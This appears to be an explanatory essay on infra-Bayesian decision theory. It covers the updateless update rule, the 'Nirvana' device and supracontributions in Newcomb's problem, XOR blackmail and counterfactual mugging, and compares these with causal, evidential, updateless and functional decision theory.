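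In the urn example, suppose both hypotheses start with a weight of ½ and the agent is told that the ball is not yellow. If yellow pays nothing, the amounts at stake are 1/3 and 2/3, and so are the new weights. If yellow pays 1, the amounts are 2/3 and 1, and the new weights are 2/5 and 3/5. The same evidence favours the second hypothesis by two to one in the first case but only by three to two in the second, because the update takes into account a prize that the agent can no longer win.

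### What the agent has to know

A Bayesian forecaster needs only a prior and some evidence to update, so she can give the same result to clients who want different things. An infra-Bayesian forecaster can't do this, because her update also requires the client's utilities and plan. Two clients who start with the same credal set and hear "not yellow" may both follow the rule correctly and still reach different beliefs, one acting as though red were certain and the other as though black were twice as likely as red.

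The computation is manageable for a small problem. Aryal and colleagues point out that the first step is linear, so it creates no new corners. A program that stores two corners for the urn will never need more than two, however many hints it receives. The difficult part is g, because the agent needs to know what its plan would have earned on every branch that the evidence has just ruled out.

Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, which discard distributions until the planned choice looks best, also give up consequentialism. Their agent has to know which option it planned to take after the hint and what the alternatives were, while an infra-Bayesian needs to know only what would have happened on the other branches. But Hanany and Klibanoff's agent still has an ordinary credal set, made up of probability distributions.

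In the earlier example with options X and Y, no credal set could preserve the agent's strict preference for an even mixture of the two after the agent learned "not yellow". The infra-Bayesian update does preserve that preference. With the payoffs divided by 3, X and Y are each worth 0.6 after the update, and the mixture is worth 0.8. This doesn't contradict Hanany and Klibanoff's impossibility proof, which covers only agents that still use maximin over a credal set after updating.

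This update also clarifies the sunk-cost objection. The fee in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example lowers every a-measure's total by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. The prize on yellow that the fee secured can affect the choice, because the urns differ in how many yellow balls they hold. Anyone who thinks lost prizes should be as irrelevant as spent money will reject this update too.

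### Is consistency worth the price?

An example from Diffractor and Vanessa illustrates the objection. An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In the first of two possible environments, the agent earns 1 if it names the side it sees and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". Always saying "tails" guarantees an expected 0.5, while naming the side it sees guarantees only 0.25. If the coin lands heads, prior-by-prior updating makes the two answers look equally good, since each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The infra-Bayesian update also adds a constant for the tails branch, 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, so the agent says "tails" as planned.

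A reader changed one number, so that saying "heads" when the coin shows heads earns 0.1 in the second environment. Before the agent sees the coin, always saying "tails" still guarantees more, 0.5 against 0.3. But once the coin shows heads, saying "heads" guarantees 0.1, while saying "tails" guarantees 0. The reader asked why the agent should follow its earlier judgement rather than its present one.

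The authors replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, since priors are subjective and nothing obvious obliges a person to stick to an earlier one. In their view, both rules describe what an agent does if its earlier self can enforce its opinions. They added that the guarantees they want from a learning agent are stated in terms of its prior, so an algorithm built to meet them should stay consistent with that prior. The comparison with Bayes' rule is only partly fair, because a Bayesian takes the same action whether she carries out her plan or ignores the branches that didn't happen. With this update, the two lead to different actions, and the choice between them rests on the appeal to the prior.

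Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised a different doubt in the same discussion. He was interested in agents of limited capacity whose models of the world change in basic ways when they meet new situations, which he calls model splintering. He wrote that the strongest arguments for dynamic consistency are Dutch-book arguments, in which someone exploits an agent's reversals through a series of trades that guarantee it a loss. These arguments depend on the agent returning to a situation much like the one it started from, which may never happen after an irreversible change of model. Armstrong did not think inconsistency was useful, but he doubted that removing all of it was worth the effort, and he asked whether an agent could instead be required not to lose too much utility through it. He also wanted a theory that could model people, who are not dynamically consistent.

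The authors saw no need for a weaker requirement in a theory that already meets the stronger one, though they said a good relaxation would be extremely interesting. They expected that practical algorithms might use simpler updates. One guess was that if an agent can always get from any state to any other, it might lose very little by forgetting everything except its current state, provided it cares enough about the distant future.

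This shows that an agent can be consistent, but Armstrong asked whether an agent that has revised its model should want to be. The update assumes that the agent could list the possible outcomes and its plan for each before the evidence came. If it discovers an outcome that was not on the list, it has no g to use. An agent also sometimes has good reason to trust its later self's reasoning over its own, for instance when the later self has had time to run more computations. The update's proponents agree that such cases call for a different kind of update, unless the agent treats the results of its computations as evidence from the start.

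## Newcomb's problem and the fictitious best outcome

In the urn and coin problems, the agent's plan had no effect on the urn or the coins, but in Newcomb's problem the contents of a box depend on a prediction of what the agent will do. Omega, a being that predicts choices extremely well, offers the agent two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Omega has already made its prediction, and it put $1 million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

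Newcomb's problem is named after the physicist William Newcomb. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) credits a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick with introducing the problem to philosophers. The essay's title referred to "two principles of choice", and philosophers have since built a decision theory on each.

Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would cause, and the agent's choice cannot change what is already in the box. If the box is full with probability p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. The theory therefore recommends two-boxing, whatever p is.

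Evidential decision theory judges an action by its expected utility given that the agent takes it, so the choice counts as evidence about what the box contains. If Omega is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. One-boxing has the higher expected utility whenever Omega's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Causal decision theorists reply that Omega has chosen to reward people who leave $1,000 behind. Kosoy favors one-boxing. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, she pointed out that people who take one box leave with $1 million and people who take both leave with $1,000, and concluded that something is wrong with a theory that recommends two-boxing.

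### Plain maximin takes both boxes

Suppose a maximin agent treats the contents of the opaque box as ambiguous, and that its utility is the amount of money it receives.

| Choice | Box full | Box empty | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The worst case for either choice is an empty box, so the agent takes both boxes. A smaller credal set would not change this, because two-boxing is $1,000 better under every distribution.

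Choosing a policy in advance solved the problem with the two coins, but it doesn't help here. The agent sees nothing relevant before it chooses, so a policy is just a choice of one box or two, and there is no evidence for the infra-Bayesian update to use.

The table allows every combination of a choice and a full or empty box. A one-boxer who plays against an accurate Omega never finds the box empty, yet the empty box determines the value of one-boxing.

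The agent cannot easily fix this with a precise model of Omega. Omega can simulate the agent, and if the agent could also simulate Omega, it could work out the prediction and do the opposite. Kosoy therefore treats predictors as a special case of an environment too complex for the agent to describe. Also, an environment responds only to actions and observations, so its description cannot include the statement "Omega knows my policy".

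### One environment for each policy

Kosoy and Appel express that statement with a set of environments, none of which refers to the agent's actual policy. The construction has three steps.

1. List every deterministic policy. In Newcomb's problem there are two, one-boxing and two-boxing.
2. For each policy, write an environment in which Omega has predicted that policy and acted on the prediction. In one environment Omega predicted one-boxing and filled the box. In the other it predicted two-boxing and left the box empty.
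3. Add Nirvana to every environment. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it receives this fictitious best outcome and the history ends.

The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments. Its hypothesis is the whole set, and it evaluates each policy by the lowest entry in its row.

| Policy | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
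| Two-box | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent now one-boxes. The $0 and $1,001,000 payoffs from the earlier table are gone, because an agent could receive them only if Omega was wrong.

In general, let e(π′) be the environment in which Omega has predicted policy π′, and let U(π, e(π′)) be the expected utility of following π there. The value of π is

min over π′ of U(π, e(π′))

If π′ leads to a contradiction with π, the entry is Nirvana, which is at least as good as anything else in the row. Such an entry does not affect the minimum, so in Newcomb's problem the value of π is U(π, e(π)), its value when Omega predicts it correctly. The prediction used to compute the value therefore changes with the agent's policy, although each environment contains a fixed prediction. As with any credal set, adding mixtures of the two environments does not change the minimum.

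Infra-Bayesians often describe the minimum as the choice of an adversary called Murphy, who wants the agent to do badly. Murphy would never mispredict the agent, because a wrong prediction would send the agent to Nirvana. Appel warns against taking this picture too literally, since Murphy is only a name for the minimum in the formula.

The original version gives Nirvana infinite reward, but a finite reward is enough here. Any value above $1,000 makes the agent one-box, and any value of at least $1 million also gives one-boxing its correct guaranteed payoff of $1 million.

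Kosoy defends giving the agent a false belief about infinite reward by arguing that the belief never conflicts with anything the agent sees. If Omega is accurate, the agent never contradicts a prediction and so never finds out that Nirvana does not exist. Both this defence and the guarantee of $1 million depend on Omega's accuracy. If Omega can make mistakes that the hypothesis leaves out, a one-boxer may open an empty box and receive nothing.

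A designer can include such mistakes by modeling the prediction separately from the money. Suppose Omega's prediction is always right, but in each environment an assistant has a 1% chance of putting the wrong amount in the box. The lowest expected values are then $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same figures that evidential decision theory gives.

The construction also helps the fruit grower whose buyer offers a contract only if he expects her to cover her trees on cold nights. Previously, her worst case was the environment without a contract, whatever she planned. In the new set, that environment includes the buyer's prediction that she will leave the trees open. If she plans to cover them and a cold night may come, she contradicts the prediction with some probability and receives infinite reward. That environment is then no longer her worst case, so planning to cover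 the trees is worth the effort. Aryal and colleagues applied the same idea in a program that one-boxes in a simulated Newcomb's problem.

### Why the agent must not toss a private coin

The trick fails if the agent can randomise in a way that Omega does not predict. Suppose Nirvana is worth $2 million and the agent one-boxes with probability q. In millions of dollars, its expected utility is

if Omega predicted one-boxing: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 2

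if Omega predicted two-boxing: q × 2 + (1 − q) × 0.001

| Probability of one-boxing | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2/3 | $1,333,333 | $1,333,667 | $1,333,333 |
| 1/2 | $1,500,000 | $1,000,500 | $1,000,500 |
| 0 | $2,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent's best choice is to one-box with probability of about 2/3, which has a calculated worst-case value of $1.33 million. The agent can't actually receive that much, because the two boxes never hold more than $1,001,000 between them. Randomizing hedges between the two predictions, much as tossing a coin hedged between red and black in the urn with unknown proportions of each. But the coin toss gave a real chance of winning, while the extra value here comes entirely from Nirvana.

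Infinite Nirvana makes matters worse because any probability strictly between 0 and 1 gives the agent some chance of contradicting either prediction, so its expected utility is infinite in both environments. The agent therefore prefers even a one-in-a-billion chance of two-boxing to certain one-boxing. It also has no reason to choose one of these probabilities over another, since they all appear to guarantee the same infinite amount. If Omega leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, an agent that tosses a fair coin earns $500 on average.

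A maximin agent loses more by giving up private coins than does the familiar kind of Bayesian that Icard describes in *Why Be Random?*, who may randomise only between options that look equally attractive. The maximin agent can recover most of this loss by using a coin that belongs to the environment. "Toss the coin and follow the result" then becomes a third action, which Omega can predict like any other, so the table gains a row and a column. If Omega leaves the box empty when it predicts a toss, tossing is worth $500 when Omega is right and Nirvana when it is wrong. The lowest value of tossing is therefore $500, and the agent one-boxes. This approach also covers an opponent who can read the agent's probabilities but can't see how the coin will land, and a machine too small to contain a good source of random numbers.

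It is simpler to keep the policies deterministic than to keep private randomisation and add an environment for every probability that Omega might predict. The second approach is harder because a single action does not reveal the probability behind it. Suppose Omega predicted that the agent would toss a fair coin, and left the box empty. An agent that always one-boxes does something a coin-tosser could also have done, so it never contradicts the prediction and receives $0. To rule out this case, the designer would have to grant Nirvana whenever the agent's policy differs from the prediction, even if its action is consistent with it.

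### Replacing Nirvana with missing probability

A later version of the theory has no state called Nirvana. When the agent contradicts a prediction, that branch simply loses its probability.

The basic object in this version is a contribution, which assigns each outcome a number from 0 to 1, like a probability distribution, except that the numbers may add up to less than 1. Infra-Bayesians interpret the missing amount as the probability of a contradiction. They usually define the theory with losses between 0 and 1, and the agent minimises its highest expected loss. If θ(x) is the mass on outcome x and L(x) is its loss, the expected loss is the sum of θ(x)L(x). Missing mass adds nothing to this sum, so it has the same effect as mass on an outcome with zero loss, which is the best possible outcome.

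The best outcome is less obvious when we convert to rewards. Let f(x) = 1 − L(x) be the reward. Then the value of f under θ is

sum over x of θ(x)f(x) + (1 − sum over x of θ(x))

Suppose an outcome with reward 0.5 has mass 0.6, and the other 0.4 is missing. The value is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, as if the missing 0.4 had gone to an outcome with the highest possible reward.

A contribution is therefore an a-measure whose constant equals its missing mass. The constant here assigns maximum utility to impossible branches, whereas in the update rule it stored what the agent would have earned on branches that did not happen.

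The agent's beliefs take the form of a supracontribution, which is a set of contributions with four properties:

- It is closed.
- It is convex.
- It includes the zero contribution, which gives every outcome a mass of 0.
- It is downward closed, so for every contribution in the set it also includes all those with the same or less mass on each outcome.

The last two properties make the sets easier to compare without changing any decisions. Removing mass can only raise the value of an option, so the smaller contributions never lower its worst case.

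Supracontributions also give a precise meaning to the idea that an infradistribution is a fuzzy property of the true distribution. The degree to which a distribution p belongs to a supracontribution is the largest number k, up to 1, for which the set includes p with all its probabilities multiplied by k. Suppose a policy's lowest value over the set is 0.9. If the true distribution belongs to the set to degree 1, the policy's expected reward is at least 0.9. If it belongs only to degree ½, half the expected reward plus ½ must be at least 0.9, so the expected reward is at least 0.8.

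Problems with several steps require a model of how the world changes. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard model in which the agent's actions change a hidden state and the agent sees only observations that depend on that state. A supra-POMDP replaces the probability distributions for the starting state and for each change of state with supracontributions.

For a problem with a predictor, each state consists of the policy that Omega predicted and the observations so far. The agent sees only the latest observation. At the start, the model allows every prediction and gives no probabilities to them. What happens next depends on the agent's action:

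- If the action agrees with the prediction, the next observation follows the rules of the problem.
- If it contradicts the prediction, only the zero contribution remains, so all the mass on that branch disappears.
- When the game ends, the prediction becomes ambiguous again, and the agent can play another round.

We can rescale the money in Newcomb's problem so that $1,000 has a reward of 0 and $1 million has a reward of 1. The other two amounts, $0 and $1,001,000, need no reward because nobody can receive them under this model.

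| Policy | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1 | 1 (no mass left) | 1 |
| Two-box | 1 (no mass left) | 0 | 0 |

The agent one-boxes, as it did with Nirvana. On this scale, it would gain nothing by randomizing with a private coin. If it one-boxed with probability q, its expected reward would be 1 if Omega predicted one-boxing and q if Omega predicted two-boxing, so its guarantee would be highest at q = 1.

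### Why not cross out the impossible cells?

Critics have complained that the trick adds outcomes only to ignore them. Anyone who knows Omega is never wrong could cross out the two mispredictions and compare $1 million with $1,000. On this view, the infinite reward contributes nothing, and the theory only returns the answer the modeller built into it.

The critics are right that, for a single game with two policies, crossing out the cells gives the same result and the theory does not derive Omega's accuracy. Evidential decision theory also needs this information, as the probability of a full box given each choice. But it matters how the agent represents the information. If a modeller crosses out cells, each policy has its own list of possible environments. With Nirvana, the agent has one list for all policies, made up of ordinary environments that respond only to actions and observations.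 It can therefore treat this list as a hypothesis, updating it and mixing it with others by the usual rules.

Some cells are also only partly impossible. Suppose Omega predicts what the agent will do if a fair coin lands heads, and sends the agent home if it lands tails. An agent with a different policy contradicts the prediction only when the coin lands heads. Crossing out the whole cell would also discard the tails branch, where nothing impossible happens. A supra-POMDP removes only the half of the probability mass on heads and still counts the rest.

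Kosoy's main reply is that a decision theory is better tested by letting an agent play the same game many times and seeing what it learns to do. Causal and evidential decision theory, as philosophers usually present them, instead assume that the agent already knows how the world works and has that knowledge in the form the theory needs. The hypothesis with Nirvana fits everything the agent will observe in repeated play, so the agent can learn it from experience, without a modeller inspecting the table. Kosoy claims that an infra-Bayesian learner will approach the best possible reward in repeated problems of this kind, as long as they satisfy a fairness condition called pseudocausality, which limits how the environment can respond to choices the agent never gets to make.

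Newcomb's problem itself provides little support for this reply, so the case for the infra-Bayesian approach has to rest on harder problems. As Kosoy acknowledges, an ordinary reinforcement learner (an agent that learns from rewards) also succeeds if it plays the original problem repeatedly, presumably because it learns that one-boxing pays more. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) presents a different formal theory of learning whose agents also learn to one-box.

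### Is an impossible outcome really the best one?

Even if the agent needs some way to represent impossible outcomes, treating them as wonderful may seem arbitrary, and Kosoy said on AXRP that she first introduced the idea as "a kind of ad hoc thing". She and Appel then noticed that they could replace the transition to Nirvana with one to an empty set of distributions, which represents a contradiction. A maximin agent takes the minimum over this set. By mathematical convention, the minimum of an empty set is infinity, because every number, however large, is a lower bound for a set with no members.

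The convention also makes sense as a statement about guarantees. A policy guarantees $1 million if it earns at least that much in every case the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis allows no cases, the policy guarantees any amount.

Appel has gone further and argued that the trick follows from the mathematics in its cleanest form. The argument begins with a description of the world from outside, which lists complete histories and includes the agent's own actions. In Newcomb's problem, this description allows two histories:

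- The agent one-boxes and receives $1 million.
- The agent two-boxes and receives $1,000.

To make a decision, the agent needs a description, from its own point of view, of the possible results of each policy. If it considers one-boxing, the first history agrees with this policy and is worth $1 million. The second contradicts it, and according to Appel, the most obvious way to convert one description into the other gives such a history the highest possible value. For the two policies, the two histories produce the same four cells as the original trick, although nobody added Nirvana.

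This is good evidence that the trick is not an arbitrary patch, but someone must still judge which histories to rule out. If a modeller also allowed the history in which the agent one-boxes and finds nothing, the worst case would again be $0.

### The mirror image

An agent that expects the worst can treat an impossible outcome as the best one. A reader suggested to Kosoy that an agent that expects the best could instead treat it as the worst one. Kosoy agreed that this would give the same answer in Newcomb's problem.

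| Agent evaluates a policy by its | A misprediction counts as | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value | Infinitely good | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-box |
| Lowest value | Infinitely bad | −∞ | −∞ | No preference |
| Highest value | Infinitely bad | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-box |
| Highest value | Infinitely good | ∞ | ∞ | No preference |

The trick works when the agent's decision rule ignores mispredictions. A pessimistic agent that believed mispredictions were infinitely bad would expect one whatever it did. Appel described such an agent as giving up, because every policy would look equally hopeless.

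Newcomb's problem therefore gives no reason to prefer pessimism to optimism. The two differ when the agent is unsure about something besides the prediction. Suppose Omega puts an unknown amount between $0 and $1 million in the opaque box when it predicts one-boxing. The pessimistic agent with Nirvana values one-boxing at $0, so it takes both boxes for $1,000. The optimistic agent values one-boxing at $1 million, so it takes only the opaque box, which may be empty.

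Kosoy prefers planning for the worst case because it comes with a guarantee. As the unknown prize shows, an agent that plans for the best case has no comparable guarantee.

### Is this evidential decision theory in disguise?

An evidential decision theorist who is certain that Omega predicts correctly also compares $1 million with $1,000 and one-boxes. Defenders of the infra-Bayesian approach accept that the two theories give the same answer here, but the theories reach it differently.

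The evidential agent needs a joint probability distribution over its own choice and the contents of the box to calculate the probability of a full box given each choice. If it is already certain that it will two-box, it gives one-boxing a probability of zero. It then cannot calculate the probability of a full box given that it one-boxes, because Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. The infra-Bayesian agent does not need a probability for its own choice or for Omega's prediction, so it can evaluate one-boxing even if it has never considered doing it.

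An evidential agent updates on what it has seen and then chooses the action that would be the best news, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy that is best across all the observations it might make. In this it follows updateless decision theory, an earlier proposal that an agent should act on the policy it would have chosen before it saw anything. According to Kosoy, that proposal had no complete mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism.

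In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing before it chooses, so this difference has no effect. Kosoy mentions two problems in which it does have an effect. In one, the agent receives a blackmail letter from someone who has predicted its reply. In the other, Omega asks for money after a coin toss that the agent has already lost.

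## A blackmail letter and a coin toss already lost

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts against the prediction always proves it wrong, but in XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, chance decides whether the agent gets to choose, so a wrong prediction can go undetected.

### A letter about termites

The version of XOR blackmail used here comes from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Levinstein and Soares (2020) published in *The Journal of Philosophy*. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking her for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if exactly one of these statements is true:

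- There are no termites, and she will pay when she gets the letter.
- There are termites, and she will not pay.

In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects in *termite dilemma* that this isn't what people usually mean by blackmail. The predictor did not bring the termites and does not threaten to.

Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. If the homeowner's policy is to pay, the letter comes only when the house is sound. She loses $1,000 with probability 0.99 and $1 million with probability 0.01, an expected loss of $990 + $10,000 = $10,990. If her policy is to refuse, the letter comes only when the house has termites, and her expected loss is $10,000. A policy of paying doesn't change the chance of termites, but raises her chance of getting the letter from 1% to 99%.

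An evidential decision theorist pays because, once the letter has arrived, paying means that the house is sound and she loses $1,000, while refusing means that it has termites and she loses $1 million. A causal decision theorist refuses because paying cannot change whether the house has termites.

The extra $990 is small, but the stakes can be much higher. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe a trading program with a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a scandal. A researcher sends it the same kind of message, asking for $100 million. A program that pays has an expected loss of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for one that refuses.

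The philosopher David Lewis criticized evidential decision theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news", using Newcomb's problem as his example. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept this criticism but reject the example, because other theories also recommend taking one box. The termite letter supports the criticism better, because the payer gets only good news in return.

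### The letter with Nirvana

The infra-Bayesian hypothesis contains one environment where the predictor expects payment and another where it expects refusal. Nirvana can be worth $0 here, which is the homeowner's best possible result.

| Policy | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10,990 | $0 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |

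Suppose she refuses and the predictor expected her to pay. With probability 0.99 the house is sound, the letter arrives, and her refusal contradicts the prediction, so she receives Nirvana. With probability 0.01 there are termites and no letter, so she loses $1 million and cannot contradict the prediction. This environment is therefore worth −$10,000.

If the predictor expected her to refuse, the letter arrives only when there are termites. If she then pays, she contradicts the prediction, and Nirvana replaces the $1 million loss. In the other 99% of cases there is no letter and no damage, so the environment is worth $0.

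Refusing has the higher minimum, and in this problem each minimum equals the policy's true expected value. For the refuser, though, the environments with the wrong and right predictions are equally bad. If Nirvana were worth −$100, the wrong prediction would become the worst case, at −$10,099. She would still refuse, but she would overestimate her expected loss.

### The mugger

Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging on the web forum LessWrong. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

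Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. With Nirvana set at $10,000, the highest payoff in the game, the worst cases are:

| Policy | Omega expects payment | Omega expects refusal | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $4,950 | $5,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that pays when Omega expects a refusal reaches Nirvana after heads and gets nothing after tails, which averages $5,000. This is only $50 more than the agent averages in the true environment. If Nirvana were worth less than $9,900, the worst case for paying would be an environment where Omega predicts wrongly, and the agent would undervalue its policy.

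The margin disappears if the coin is biased so that heads has a probability of only 0.1. Paying is then actually worth $8,990, but an agent that pays when Omega expects a refusal reaches Nirvana only one time in ten, so paying is worth only $1,000 in that environment. The agent still prefers paying to refusing, but it would accept $2,000 to leave before the toss, giving up a policy worth more than four times as much. Nirvana has to be worth more when the agent is less likely to be able to prove Omega's prediction wrong, which is one reason Kosoy and Appel first made it infinite.

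### Why the agent still pays after heads

The table describes a choice of policy made before the toss. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent must update, and the result depends on how it updates.

The infra-Bayesian update keeps a mass of ½ on heads in each environment and stores the value of the tails branch as a constant, which is $5,000 if Omega expects payment and $0 if it expects refusal. Rescaling would not change the order of the options, so the amounts can stay in dollars. Prior-by-prior updating instead gives heads a probability of 1 in both environments and discards the tails branch.

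| Update | Action after heads | Omega expects payment | Omega expects refusal | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | Pay | −$50 + $5,000 = $4,950 | $5,000 + $0 = $5,000 | $4,950 |
| Infra-Bayesian | Refuse | $5,000 + $5,000 = $10,000 | $0 + $0 = $0 | $0 |
| Prior by prior | Pay | −$100 | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Prior by prior | Refuse | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

With the stored constant, the agent sees the same four values as before the toss and pays. Without the constant, it refuses to pay, even though both environments still contain Nirvana.

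The homeowner's choice also depends on the update. If she conditions each environment on the letter's arrival, paying has a worst case of −$1,000. Refusing has a worst case of −$1 million, because in the environment where the blackmailer expects a refusal, the letter is sent only when there are termites, so she pays. With the infra-Bayesian update, the worst cases remain −$10,990 for paying and −$10,000 for refusing, so she refuses.

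An agent with Nirvana and prior-by-prior updating therefore makes the evidential choice in both problems. It also needs the constant in order to follow the policy it would have chosen in advance.

### What the other theories advise

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both refuse to pay Omega, while updateless decision theory pays. A causal theorist refuses because paying after heads only causes the loss of $100. An evidential theorist refuses because they already know the coin landed heads, so paying is no longer evidence of any prize.

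| Decision theory | Termite letter | Omega's request after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Refuse | Refuse |
| Evidential | Pay | Refuse |
| Updateless | Refuse | Pay |
| Infra-Bayesian | Refuse | Pay |

Functional decision theory is a close relative of updateless decision theory. According to an exchange published by the research institute MIRI, an agent following it chooses the output of its algorithm that has the best effects wherever that algorithm runs, including inside a predictor.

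It refuses to pay what the termite letter demands, because the homeowner's algorithm influences whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites. For a 1% risk, the formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives −$11,000 for paying and −$10,000 for refusing. The expected value of paying is actually −$10,990. The formula's figure is $10 lower because it counts the $1,000 payment even when the house has termites, when a payer would receive no letter.

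Whether an agent using functional decision theory pays Omega depends on which probabilities it puts into the formula. If it uses its probabilities after seeing heads, paying is worth −$100. It pays only if it uses its probabilities from before the toss, as an updateless agent does.

### The dispute over paying

The argument against paying is that the coin has landed, the $10,000 is out of reach, and the agent would be $100 better off keeping its money. In Nesov's version, the agent can't have signed a contract in advance, because it hears about the game only after the toss. Nesov asked whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit could count as winning.

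Soares and Fallenstein give the main argument for choosing by policy. An agent that chooses a policy can always copy one that acts only on its latest information, since "do whatever looks best after each observation" is itself a policy, but the reverse is not always possible. Even under causal decision theory, an agent should pay for a way to commit itself before a problem of this kind begins.

A causal theorist can accept all this and still refuse to pay. Being the kind of agent that pays may be better, just as having bought insurance may be better, but that doesn't make it sensible to pay after the event for a policy one never bought. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of functional decision theory, traces the theory to the idea that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. People who refuse Omega's request judge the single act instead.

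Letting causal agents rewrite themselves doesn't settle the matter either. Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal agent would commit itself only for problems that start after it rewrites itself. If someone had already copied its original program and used the copy to predict it, the agent would see no causal link between its commitment and that prediction, and so no reason to commit.

Another objection is that an agent might not care what happens on branches it knows to be unreal, and it is hard to say why that preference would be irrational. Defenders reply with a symmetric game. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while one that always refuses gains nothing.

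The symmetric game shows that an agent can lose money by not caring about other branches, but it doesn't show that the agent should pay in Nesov's original game. In the symmetric game, if the agent knows that it will act the same way after heads and tails, paying is evidence that it will receive money on the branch it is in. An evidential agent could pay for that reason and still refuse in Nesov's game, where it can't receive any money after paying.

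A reader in the LessWrong discussion *counterfactual mugging* raised a different difficulty by inventing "No-mega", who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Before the box opens, the policy of paying Omega has an expected value of (1 − p) × $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of p × $10,000. Refusing is better when p is above about 0.33.

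The advice to pay is therefore less general than it first appears. An updateless agent that meets Omega knows it has not met No-mega, but it cannot use that fact to change its policy. If it originally thought No-mega likely enough, it must refuse to pay. The infra-Bayesian agent depends on its starting beliefs in the same way, and if those beliefs left out Omega's game, it has no constant to use.

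The LessWrong Wiki points out that if Omega comes back, paying now can improve the agent's chance of winning $10,000 in the next round, so even a causal agent seems to have reason to pay. The disagreement is therefore about a game that is played only once. The infra-Bayesian calculation cannot resolve it, because anyone who doubts that the agent should still honour its earlier plan will also doubt the update.

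### How close is this to functional decision theory?

Infra-Bayesians describe their decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory. The choices in the two problems support that description if the agent using functional decision theory keeps its probabilities from before the coin toss.

They also agree about more ordinary threats. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a researcher can release a virus that will cost a trading program $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if the program will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. If Nirvana is worth $0, the infra-Bayesian agent's worst case is −$100 million under a policy of paying and $0 under a policy of refusing, so it refuses.

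Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same answer for a similar threat in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In their theory, an agent that has received the threat and is considering refusing should imagine a world in which nobody threatened it, because its algorithm would have deterred the blackmailer. An infra-Bayesian agent does not have to imagine that world, because its hypothesis rules out a threat followed by a refusal. That branch therefore counts as Nirvana and does not affect the worst case.

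This avoids a problem that functional decision theory has not solved. To evaluate an action, a functional agent must ask what would be true if its algorithm gave an output that it does not actually give, which is like asking what would follow if 7 were even. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that there is no full theory of such questions, or of how similar two algorithms must be for one to count as a copy of the other. An infra-Bayesian treats each possible prediction as a separate environment that a program can simulate. Someone must still decide which events in those environments depend on the prediction, much as a functional decision theorist must decide where the agent's algorithm appears in the world.

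The theories also treat ambiguity differently. Suppose Omega's coin may have any bias at all. A functional agent that considers every bias equally likely gives heads a probability of ½ before the toss, so it pays. An infra-Bayesian agent that keeps every bias in its set refuses, because in the worst case the coin always lands heads and paying loses $100. If it knew that the probability of heads was between 0.1 and 0.9, and Nirvana were infinite, it would pay, because paying would have an expected gain of at least $910.

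"Updateless decision theory with maximin" is therefore a more accurate description than "approximate functional decision theory". Kosoy and Appel proved a result close to this. If a single known environment depends on the agent's policy, and plans for the distant future have little effect on the present, their agent chooses the same policy as an updateless agent. If there are several such environments, it chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value.

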